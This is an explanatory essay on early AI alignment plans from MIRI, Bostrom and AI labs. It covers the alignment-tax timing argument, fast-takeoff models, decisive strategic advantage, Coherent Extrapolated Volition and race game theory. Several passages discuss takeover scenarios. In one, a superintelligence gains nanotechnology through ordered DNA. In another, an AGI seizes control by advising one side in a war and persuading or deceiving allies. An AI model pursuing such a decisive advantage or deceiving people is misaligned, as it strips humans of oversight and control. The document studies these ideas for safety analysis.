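# Early AI alignment plans that assumed one careful, well-resourced AGI project

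## What the plans assumed about the developer of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. From about 2000, a small group of researchers and philosophers argued that building it carelessly could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Over the next two decades, several of them wrote plans for avoiding that. The plans came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford; and people at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. The plans differed a good deal on what the AGI was for, but most assumed that it would be built by a single project that was well ahead of everybody else, secretive, careful and able to take its time.

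The plans all addressed the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. If a team could align its system quickly and cheaply, it would matter much less who built AGI first. The plans assumed that no team could, and most of their requirements for the developer followed from the time alignment would take.

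### The timing argument

The argument assumes that an aligned AGI takes longer to build than an unaligned one, because alignment is extra work. It also assumes that an unaligned AGI would be a catastrophe for everyone, including the people who switch it on.

Suppose a careful project could build an unaligned system in U years, alignment adds D years, and the fastest careless rival needs R years. The careful project finishes at U + D and the rival at R, so the careful project gets there first only if

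U + D < R, which is the same as D < R − U.

The right-hand side, R − U, is the careful project's lead over its nearest rival, and so the most time it can spend on safety before the rival overtakes it. The lead has to be longer than the delay. Good intentions help only if they change one of the three numbers.

The second premise is a strong one because it counts near misses as failures. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives the example of an alien species that shares almost all human values but hardly ever gets bored. Such a species might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with tiny variations, and its future would lack almost everything people care about. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further, arguing that capabilities jump once a system reaches AGI, so developers get one attempt and cannot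 learn from a failed one. It attributes this position to people around MIRI and notes that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and the staff of the major AI labs do not hold it.

Finishing first is also not quite enough. If the careful project wins by a year, the rival's system will still be just as dangerous when it is finished, so the aligned system, or the people in charge of it, must do something about it during that year.

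Much of the vocabulary for these assumptions comes from Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Some writers also use the word loosely for a single AGI project. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. MIRI later planned for something narrower, a "pivotal act", which is an action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's prospects, such as preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence.

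### How much longer an aligned system might take

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, estimated the delay in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), an entry for the explanatory website Arbital. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. He thought the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He was counting serial time, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so a project cannot shorten it simply by hiring more people.

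In the notation above, D is at least the smaller of U/2 and 2. For a project that could build an unaligned system in four years, both are two years. A two-year project would need at least one extra year, and a ten-year project at least two. Yudkowsky meant these figures as minimums. In a comment on the same page, he doubted that any experienced software manager would believe that 1.5 times as long was enough. The careful project in his comparison also only has to keep its chance of success above one in four. A team that wanted a nine in ten chance would presumably need longer, but he gave no figure for that.

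He based part of his case on other kinds of engineering. A space probe needs extraordinary checking before launch because nobody can repair it afterwards. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of larger Linux projects, and he guessed that they spent well over 50% more time on each function. He also warned that people underestimate new problems in AI, recalling the old story in which somebody gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project.

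The rest of the case is about how a careful AGI team would work. According to the Arbital list, the team would build tools for inspecting the system's reasoning, perhaps including a second AI trained on different data to check the first. It would send major decisions through people, which would limit how fast anything could happen. It would let the AGI optimize only small parts of itself, so the team would do by hand what a careless rival would leave to self-improvement. If something happened that nobody could explain, the team would stop, while the rival would try patches until the system seemed to run again.

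All this makes some delay plausible, but it is weaker evidence of how long the delay would be. Several of the analogies are about money or effort and give little information about time. For example, Yudkowsky says NASA paid about 100 times as much per line for some nearly bug-free code. The 50% figure is his judgement of what is normal when a project faces strict demands.

Researchers now call this quantity the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divides it into lost performance, development effort, and time to deployment. The timing argument concerns time to deployment. A system can match its competitors on performance and cost and still arrive too late, so *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats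 date as a separate category.

Leike gave figures from existing, much weaker systems. He guessed that the total development cost of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of GPT-3's. The alignment training took about nine months the first time, and OpenAI later completed a comparable process in three. On some benchmarks, alignment training even improved performance. These figures are much more optimistic than Yudkowsky's, but Leike warned against extrapolating the time saved, because more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and the methods for supervising work that people struggle to evaluate were still under development.

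LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* reports that Christiano distinguishes between making developers willing to bear the alignment tax and reducing it. The early plans also called for a willing developer, but they added the condition that no competitor was close behind, so that the developer could bear the tax.

### A worked example

A careful project could be a year ahead of a careless rival in building an unaligned system and still lose. For example, it might need four years to build an unaligned system and two more to align it, while the rival, with worse ideas or fewer people, needs five years to build an unaligned one. The careful project would then finish its aligned system a year after the rival finished, and on the second premise everyone would lose.

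The outcome depends on the delay and the lead. In every row below, the careful project could have built an unaligned system in four years.

| Delay for alignment | Rival needs | Lead | Aligned system ready after | Result for the careful project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | Loses by 1 year |
| 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 6 years | Ties |
| 2 years | 7 years | 3 years | 6 years | Wins by 1 year |
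| 9 months | 5 years | 1 year | 4 years 9 months | Wins by 3 months |
| 4 years | 7 years | 3 years | 8 years | Loses by 1 year |

The nine-month delay in the table is how long OpenAI's first round of alignment training took. If alignment work continued to take only that long, a one-year lead would be enough. If it made AGI faster to build, the careful project would not need a lead at all, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a tax below zero is at least plausible. With a four-year delay, even a project with a three-year lead would fall behind.

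The table treats the numbers as independent, but in practice they would depend on one another. A rival that reads the leader's papers, hires its staff or steals its code needs fewer years than it would alone. A leader that sees the rival gaining may cut the delay short and finish on time with a system it has not properly aligned.

### Why a fast takeoff pointed to a single winner

A lead of a year or two seemed enough to settle the fate of the world because of the idea of a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks. Car makers and chip makers have had similar leads and lost them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the Singularity Institute, used the older name "intelligence explosion" for a chain of events by which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

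Bostrom set out the mechanism in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarized in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) for an online reading group. He reserved "fast" for takeoffs of minutes to days, called months or years "moderate", and called decades or centuries "slow". His model is one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system's own work, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, intelligence grows even faster.

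How far ahead the leader gets depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader has a superintelligence about 51 weeks before the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts three years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for two years, which leaves plenty of time for spying, poaching and government intervention. Bostrom separately examined how large such gaps tend to be in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, which is extraordinarily fast by historical standards but slow enough that a rival one year behind would still be in the race.

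The reasoning applies equally to a careless project. A fast takeoff makes coming first more valuable for any project, which is why losing by a year in the example is so bad.

Some people doubted the mechanism at the time. Grace thought the argument, as she reconstructed it, did not hold, and considered the step from human-level AI to crossover the most controversial. She used Google to show how weak the feedback can be. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would come faster by about that much. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He observed that even a 10,000-fold increase in its productivity would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold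 increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast change in capabilities would give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

### Six assumptions about the project

Together, the timing argument and the single-winner picture imply that whoever builds AGI must meet demanding requirements. The plans varied in how much they relied on each idea.

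1. One project is in front, and it is the careful one. Only the fastest rival matters to the sum, so a new competitor can shorten the lead and can never lengthen it.

2. Its lead is long. On Yudkowsky's floor this means more than two years for any project that could build an unaligned system in four years or more.

3. Its security is strong. Suppose the rival in the table needs seven years, but steals a working design at the end of year four. It can then launch almost at once, and the three-year lead is gone. Yudkowsky's careful team would not even rent Amazon's servers, because it would not trust Amazon with the code and would not want its AI in close contact with the internet.

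4. There is enough time to solve the problem. This is separate from the lead, which only measures the distance to the rival. If alignment takes ten years of serial work, a team three years ahead fails anyway, unless it or somebody else did most of the work beforehand. A fast takeoff makes this harder to satisfy, since it removes the chance to find mistakes and correct them as systems improve, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives in its textbook as the main advantage of a slow one.

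5. Its leaders are committed to caution, and stay committed. At the end of year four they could have a system that works and that they must not switch on. They then have to spend two more years on it, with investors or ministers asking why, and perhaps with news of a rival who is nearly finished.

6. The world lets the project proceed. A team on the way to a decisive strategic advantage is a threat to every government that notices it. Christiano thought an economically dominant AI firm much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Bostrom had warned in 2005 that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opposing powers were still strong.

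## The Singularity Institute's plan to build the first safe AI itself

For roughly its first decade, the Singularity Institute planned to build the first superintelligence itself. A small team would work out a theory of "Friendly AI", the institute's name for AI that helps people and does not harm them. The team would then use that theory to build a superintelligence before anyone else built one without it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained that the institute had launched its own Friendly AI project and was also trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas.

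The team would write a "seed AI", which the LessWrong wiki entry *Seed AI* defines as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. That would spare the team from writing the superintelligence itself line by line. Yudkowsky had described an earlier strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*, but later added a note calling parts of it obsolete because a better understanding of seed AI might let people build one with fewer resources than he had thought.

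The institute's recruiting page, *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, indicates what kind of team Yudkowsky wanted. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who at first took the page for a parody, quotes parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. According to these passages, some tasks could be separated from the deep AI problems and given to any good programmer, so there might be a few places for "nongeniuses", with very tight competition for them. The team would probably work in Java. Yudkowsky also said he was looking for olympiad winners and older people with comparable records, and wanted as wide a variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group.

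The institute was still recruiting in 2012. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* called the people it needed "superhero mathematicians", who had to be trustworthy and altruistic as well as extremely intelligent. The same post described the institute as one of the non-profits with less than $1 million a year, which struggle to attract good executives.

### What the AI would do

Yudkowsky called the hoped-for system a Transition Guide. It would be well above human intelligence and able to affect the world in ways that no group of people could. He thought it could acquire powerful technology very quickly. If it worked out how proteins fold, it could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into protein, and it would have nanotechnology as soon as the orders came back. He meant this only as an illustration, since he thought a superhuman mind would be enormously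 powerful anyway. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, and this has not led to nanotechnology, though designing a working machine out of proteins is harder than predicting their shapes.

The Transition Guide would also have to deal with every AI that came after it. Yudkowsky expected it to become a "Sysop", in effect a single operating system for the solar system, which would stop people from attacking or enslaving one another and otherwise leave them alone. Bostrom's term for such a system is "singleton".

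He argued for a Sysop because he thought the alternative, in which each new superintelligence founded its own society with its own rules, would not last. Most of these AIs might be benevolent, but he compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and it would take over everyone not already behind another AI's defences. If defences were good enough to prevent that, they would also protect a society whose rulers tortured its inhabitants, and no one outside could stop it.

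Under the Sysop, everyone alive at the time could stay on Earth or move their mind onto a computer, and each would receive one six-billionth of the solar system. Yudkowsky insisted that this was his personal forecast and that the programmers would not decide it. The AI would set up a Sysop only if it agreed with him about the consequences.

### Why the builders would not choose its values

A team that could build such a system could in principle have given it any goal. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the system should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where those wishes agreed.

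Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, and working that out takes only one extra fact. Working out what Fred would want from a superintelligence takes far more, because he would have to learn a great deal and perhaps change his mind about what matters.

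The AI would model people in as much detail as it needed and track how reliable the results were. It would estimate how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes were, how much they contradicted one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the present-day person. It would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the project was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

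Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic". It was mainly meant to find out what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a constitution, another AI or nothing. He changed his mind about some of the weighting rules while writing, left both versions in the text, and said that in 2005 he might scrap the whole idea.

Yudkowsky didn't want the programmers to pick the AI's values, partly because they might be wrong. He pointed out that most people in 1800 would have been horrified by parts of American life in 2000, including parts that we now think are obviously right, so a team that wrote down its own principles might make its own mistakes permanent. He also thought the programmers had no claim to a larger vote than anybody else. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would tell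 them not to write in their current beliefs and to include everyone in the extrapolation, and he thought he should follow the same advice.

The last reason was strategic. Other people would have much less reason to fight over the first AI if it was going to consult all of humanity than if it was going to enforce its builders' politics. But this works only if outsiders believe that the AI will consult everyone, and Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt that they could. In 2001 he had argued against regulation partly because no inspector could verify that a team had built a Friendly AI correctly. A foreign government would face the same difficulty in checking whose wishes the institute's AI was going to follow.

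The programmers could switch the AI off before the final launch, but could not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. After a rejection, they could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three tries. Choosing among three options would give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, whereas sixteen tries would let them keep going until they got a result they happened to like.

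Yudkowsky openly discussed a serious problem with the proposal. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to let people create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a built-in bill of rights, because he thought that would be a way of taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. The Last Judge was the only protection. The builders would also influence the result by choosing how to define "knew more" and "grown up farther together", since neither has a neutral definition. Yudkowsky accepted this and asked only that they do their best not to abuse that influence.

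### Whether insight would decide the race

The plan could work only if the institute finished first, and it had very little money. Yudkowsky argued that building AI depended mostly on understanding. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he pictured the intelligence researchers would need to create AI as a line, with the best current projects as peaks below it. As computers improve, brute force can replace more of the thinking, so the line drops. The first AI appears when the line touches the highest peak, which would belong to the cleverest team.

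He thought that more computing power would not make it any easier to work out how to make an AI Friendly, but would help careless teams succeed with methods they did not understand. He therefore thought the best time to build Friendly AI was soon after computers became just powerful enough, when only the best researchers could build an AI and those researchers were the most likely to take safety seriously. With far more computing power than necessary, a good hacker might build one, or somebody might do so by accident.

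In 2001 Yudkowsky also thought safety would take much less work than he later came to believe. He expected Friendliness to need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. A rival that skipped this work would save so little time that differences in funding or in the researchers' ability would matter more. A slightly better team could therefore be careful and still finish first, whereas his 2017 estimate, described earlier, implies that it would need a substantial lead.

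He allowed for one exception in 2001. If computing power were so plentiful that blind search, such as simulated evolution, worked as well as deliberate design, Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive this situation with ten leading projects, provided they all took Friendliness seriously, but not with a hundred.

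He did not offer much evidence that understanding would matter more than money. It was a reasonable guess when nobody knew how to build AGI, since a large budget is of little use to people who do not know what to spend it on. But he said explicitly that nobody knew how much computing power AI would need, and the institute was relying on that amount being small.

### Strategies that need everyone, a majority or one group

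*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains why the institute preferred building a safe AI itself to working on laws or treaties. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

Some strategies need everyone's cooperation, so a single defector can ruin them. He considered such plans, including a worldwide agreement never to develop AI, unworkable. Other strategies need a majority, for instance of voters, legislators or countries. These sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a good deal of luck. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to do a particular job. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

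He thought a majority would be enough if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones. Society could then treat dangerous AIs much as it treats criminals. Laws could make researchers report how they were keeping their systems safe and punish those whose systems did harm. He doubted that these conditions would hold, because an AI's abilities might jump suddenly. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each time the physicists pulled out the control rod a little, the reaction rose and levelled off, until they pulled it out a little further and the reaction kept growing, doubling every two minutes.

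Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 against strategies that depend on everyone's cooperation, or a majority's. He wrote that calls to give up AI assume a "we" that does not exist, and that anyone who claimed to be able to organize such an effort should first try getting the whole world to give up nuclear weapons. A partial ban, he argued, would leave AI development to the countries and groups that ignored it. He thought regulation would probably make unworkable safety rules compulsory, because legislators would favor features that sounded unbreakable. He preferred to trust the researchers at the most advanced projects, whom he expected to be the cleverest.

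The hundred-million-dollar comparison shows that a local strategy is easier to begin, but it is much weaker evidence that the strategy will work. The institute did not need its rivals' consent, but one careless team that finished earlier could defeat its plan completely, just as one defector can defeat a worldwide ban.

### Hanson's objection that progress is spread out

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this gave far too much weight to a single team. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for one AI suddenly becoming far more capable than the rest of the world.

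Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements made by different people in different places. Firms copy one another, buy one another's products and hire one another's staff, so a leader rarely gets far ahead. He thought the big transitions of the past supported this view. Early humans could not share their genetic advantages with other species, and displaced many of those species. Farming could spread partly by imitation, and industry spread even more easily, so being first brought a smaller relative advantage each time. He expected AI to be more like farming and industry, with many firms specializing and trading parts.

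He also thought an intelligent system would need an enormous amount of knowledge, which a clever design could not replace. He defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If knowledge is the bottleneck, a small team with a brilliant idea still has years of work ahead and is unlikely to do it faster than everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry, Hanson's examples, had changed what people could do but left the human brain that produced the next invention much the same. An AI could improve the system that was doing the inventing. He pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours and very similar in design, but who have almost no science or technology. A fairly small change in design, he argued, had made a huge difference in ability. He also doubted that AIs with different designs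 could trade parts, since one system's knowledge might be useless to another. And if the leader's improvement took days or weeks, its ideas would not have time to leak.

I think neither of them could have settled this with the evidence they had.

Hanson's examples all come from economies run by human brains, the condition Yudkowsky expected to change. Yudkowsky's best example was a single event in evolution that took at least hundreds of thousands of years. He returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which has a section on local versus distributed explosions and describes the wider subject as an open problem.

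### Karnofsky's objections to the institute

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more worried about the institute itself. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), he explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to it and suggested that its work might increase the danger.

He thought that an AGI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, however carefully its designers had reasoned, because any error in their theory would be built into a system that nobody could stop. The institute's claim was more modest than he feared. It hoped to guarantee what the AI would try to do, but admitted that it could not guarantee the outcome. Much of his objection still applies, because the team could still be wrong about which goal to give the AI.

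Karnofsky also argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, a "tool" AGI that would work like Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. People could use such a tool to study AI safety before anyone built an "agent" that acted by itself. Yudkowsky replied in a separate post that June. He wrote that people could not check a superhuman plan for, say, a new technology the way a driver can check whether a route makes sense. He also argued that building a tool that reliably produced safe plans would take much of the same expertise as building a Friendly agent.

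Karnofsky also criticized the organization itself. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and little sign that the staff were as exceptionally rational as they seemed to believe. These doubts mattered because the plan depended on one team being both the cleverest and the most careful in the world. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on that argument.

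Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was making comprehensive changes.

MIRI was also becoming less committed to building the AI itself. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it needed a project far more concerned about safety than any that existed. MIRI later planned for a limited AGI and a pivotal act, and eventually gave up that plan as well.

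### What frontier training has cost

Companies now build the most capable AI systems by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and a few brilliant programmers working in Java could not have competed with this method. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about $490 million on training its model Grok 4. The Singularity Institute's income was less than $1 million a year, so it would have needed more than 490 years of income to pay for that training.

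The figure counts less against local strategies in general. Yudkowsky's example of a local strategy involved $100 million in a single place, and $490 million is only about five times that. Several companies have raised far more without a vote or treaty. The plan's failed assumption was that a small charity could be the local group.

Insight also still matters, not just money. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Better methods had made a strong model much cheaper to train. But DeepSeek had built on other people's published work and published many of those methods itself, so the savings soon spread to other teams.

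Later events support Hanson on that point. Several companies have stayed close to one another at the frontier, and ideas have spread quickly between them. He was also right that capable systems would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but he was too hopeful about Cyc. The successful systems learned their knowledge from data, using fairly simple and general methods. Yudkowsky claimed some support for his view in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and surpassed earlier versions within days. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task.

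Somebody may also still find a way to build AGI for much less than the price of a 2025 training run. And that price doesn't show what will happen once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, which is when Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the others.

Modern training resembles the exception Yudkowsky described in 2001, which is more awkward for the institute's own purposes. Like simulated evolution, gradient descent, the usual training method, searches for a system that performs well without anyone designing how that system thinks. Yudkowsky also thought that if funding turned out to matter much more than the researchers' intelligence, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

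## Bostrom's leading project with time to spend on safety

The Singularity Institute had planned to win the race to AGI itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how large a lead the winning project, whoever ran it, was likely to have and what it could do with that lead. A large enough lead would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, so it could stop anyone from catching up and take as long as it liked to make its system safe. If its lead were small, it would have to choose between safety and winning.

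### How a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to leave one winner and a takeoff lasting decades to leave several competing projects. He thought a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome, because one project can still win even if two are in takeoff at the same time. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the rival is six months behind. A system takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. That gives the leader three months to disable a project that still depends mainly on human researchers. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening once the first gets over the top and starts down the other side.

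How wide it opens depends on the growth curve, and the book includes a simple one. Let I be the system's capability and c the constant effort that people put into improving it. If the system gets easier to improve as it gets more capable, then after the crossover

dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

Bostrom chose c so that capability doubled every 18 months before the system contributed anything. After the crossover, the first doubling takes only 7.5 months, and just before month 18 the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. A rival on the same curve, six months behind, would by then have less than quadrupled its capability since its own crossover. If both systems had kept doubling every 18 months, a six-month lead would have left the leader about 26% ahead. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration, and nearly all of the gap between the two systems comes from assuming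 that improvement keeps getting easier.

Leaders in most industries lose ground because other firms copy them. Bostrom thought an AI project might avoid some of this copying. A rival that is too far behind may not understand the leader's advances, or may lack the technology to use them. An AI doing the research would also have no disgruntled colleagues for a rival to hire or bribe. But he admitted in a note that an AI might be especially easy to steal, because a thief could carry it out on a memory stick.

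### Lags in past technology races

To estimate how large the gap between AI projects might be, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. He described the lags as very approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
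| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. The lags are about as long as a moderate takeoff, so they are very little help in predicting whether two projects would overlap in that case.

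The historical lags are less encouraging about time for safety. The median is 20 months, but three lags were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. A project that needed two years for alignment, the lead MIRI later asked for, would have had enough time in half of these races and far too little in the others. The fusion figure also depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion reactions in 1953, but it did not test one that got most of its power from fusion until 1955. Counting the earlier test cuts the lag to less than a year.

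Six races between the same two governments are a small sample, and all six involved rockets or nuclear material, which take a long time to make. Code is much easier to copy. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison and gave the example of public-key cryptography. Academics discovered two of its most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, unaware that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. He found it harder to estimate lags for large software projects, because companies release software in instalments and competing products rarely do exactly the same things.

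Many followers in these races used espionage and published information, and knowing that somebody had already succeeded also helped them. Bostrom thought lags had shrunk over the long run as knowledge spread more quickly. For example, early on, China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years.

### Turning the lead into time

In the book's most optimistic example of a leader using its time, the leading project develops whole brain emulations, which are detailed copies of human brains running on a computer, six months before any rival. If the emulations were cooperative, patient and 100,000 times as fast as a human brain, they could work on AI safety for what would feel to them like 50,000 years before a rival had emulations too. If the project also used those six months to form a singleton, the emulations would have no deadline.

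This would work best if the problem can be solved by thinking. If researchers have to run slow experiments on real AI systems, faster minds will mostly spend their extra time waiting. It also requires emulation to come before advanced AI, and Bostrom doubted that people should try to make that happen.

A human organization with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve that monopoly. The American government instead offered in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom listed several reasons people hold back in such situations, including risk aversion, moral rules, and confusion about what would happen next. He expected a superintelligent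 AI to have fewer inhibitions.

This is a problem for a safety plan because people careful enough to spend years on alignment are probably also reluctant to shut down everyone else's projects by force, and without a shutdown they will lose their lead.

### Doubts about a single winner

Many critics disputed the case for a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence*. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the book's arguments circular because their scenarios are plausible only if some important part of the takeoff is already fast. A post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued, compared Bostrom's takeoff times with the world economy's doubling time of about fifteen years.

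Katja Grace raised a different problem in the discussion under her reading-group post. Before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader would therefore struggle to get far ahead until its own system was doing most of the research.

Readers in the same discussion looked for cases in which a small group had conquered a much larger one. One suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by smallpox and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered years later that an AGI would find allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a war between human factions. That is a fair answer, but a project that depends on allies has to persuade or deceive them, and a technological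 lead alone may not be enough for that.

Paul Christiano, who doubted that AI was exceptional unless capabilities jumped, described one way a small company could still become dominant. If the world suddenly discovered that a resource such as AI research ability was worth far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people openly discussed the possibility beforehand.

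Kokotajlo had several times heard people dismiss Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture because, like Hanson, they expected progress to be spread across many projects. His AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that one project could still gain a decisive advantage under those conditions. Bostrom's example of the cyclists shows how that might happen, since the leader only needs to be the first to reach a period of rapid improvement.

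### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to analyze how much safety work the leading project will do if it does not have a decisive advantage yet and has a rival close behind. Bostrom included a version of this analysis in his book.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has an ability c, which combines skill and luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

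A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can do one of two things:

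- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the second team expects (1 − e) × s.
- It can overtake. To do this it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins, and expects about s − Δ.

The second team does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

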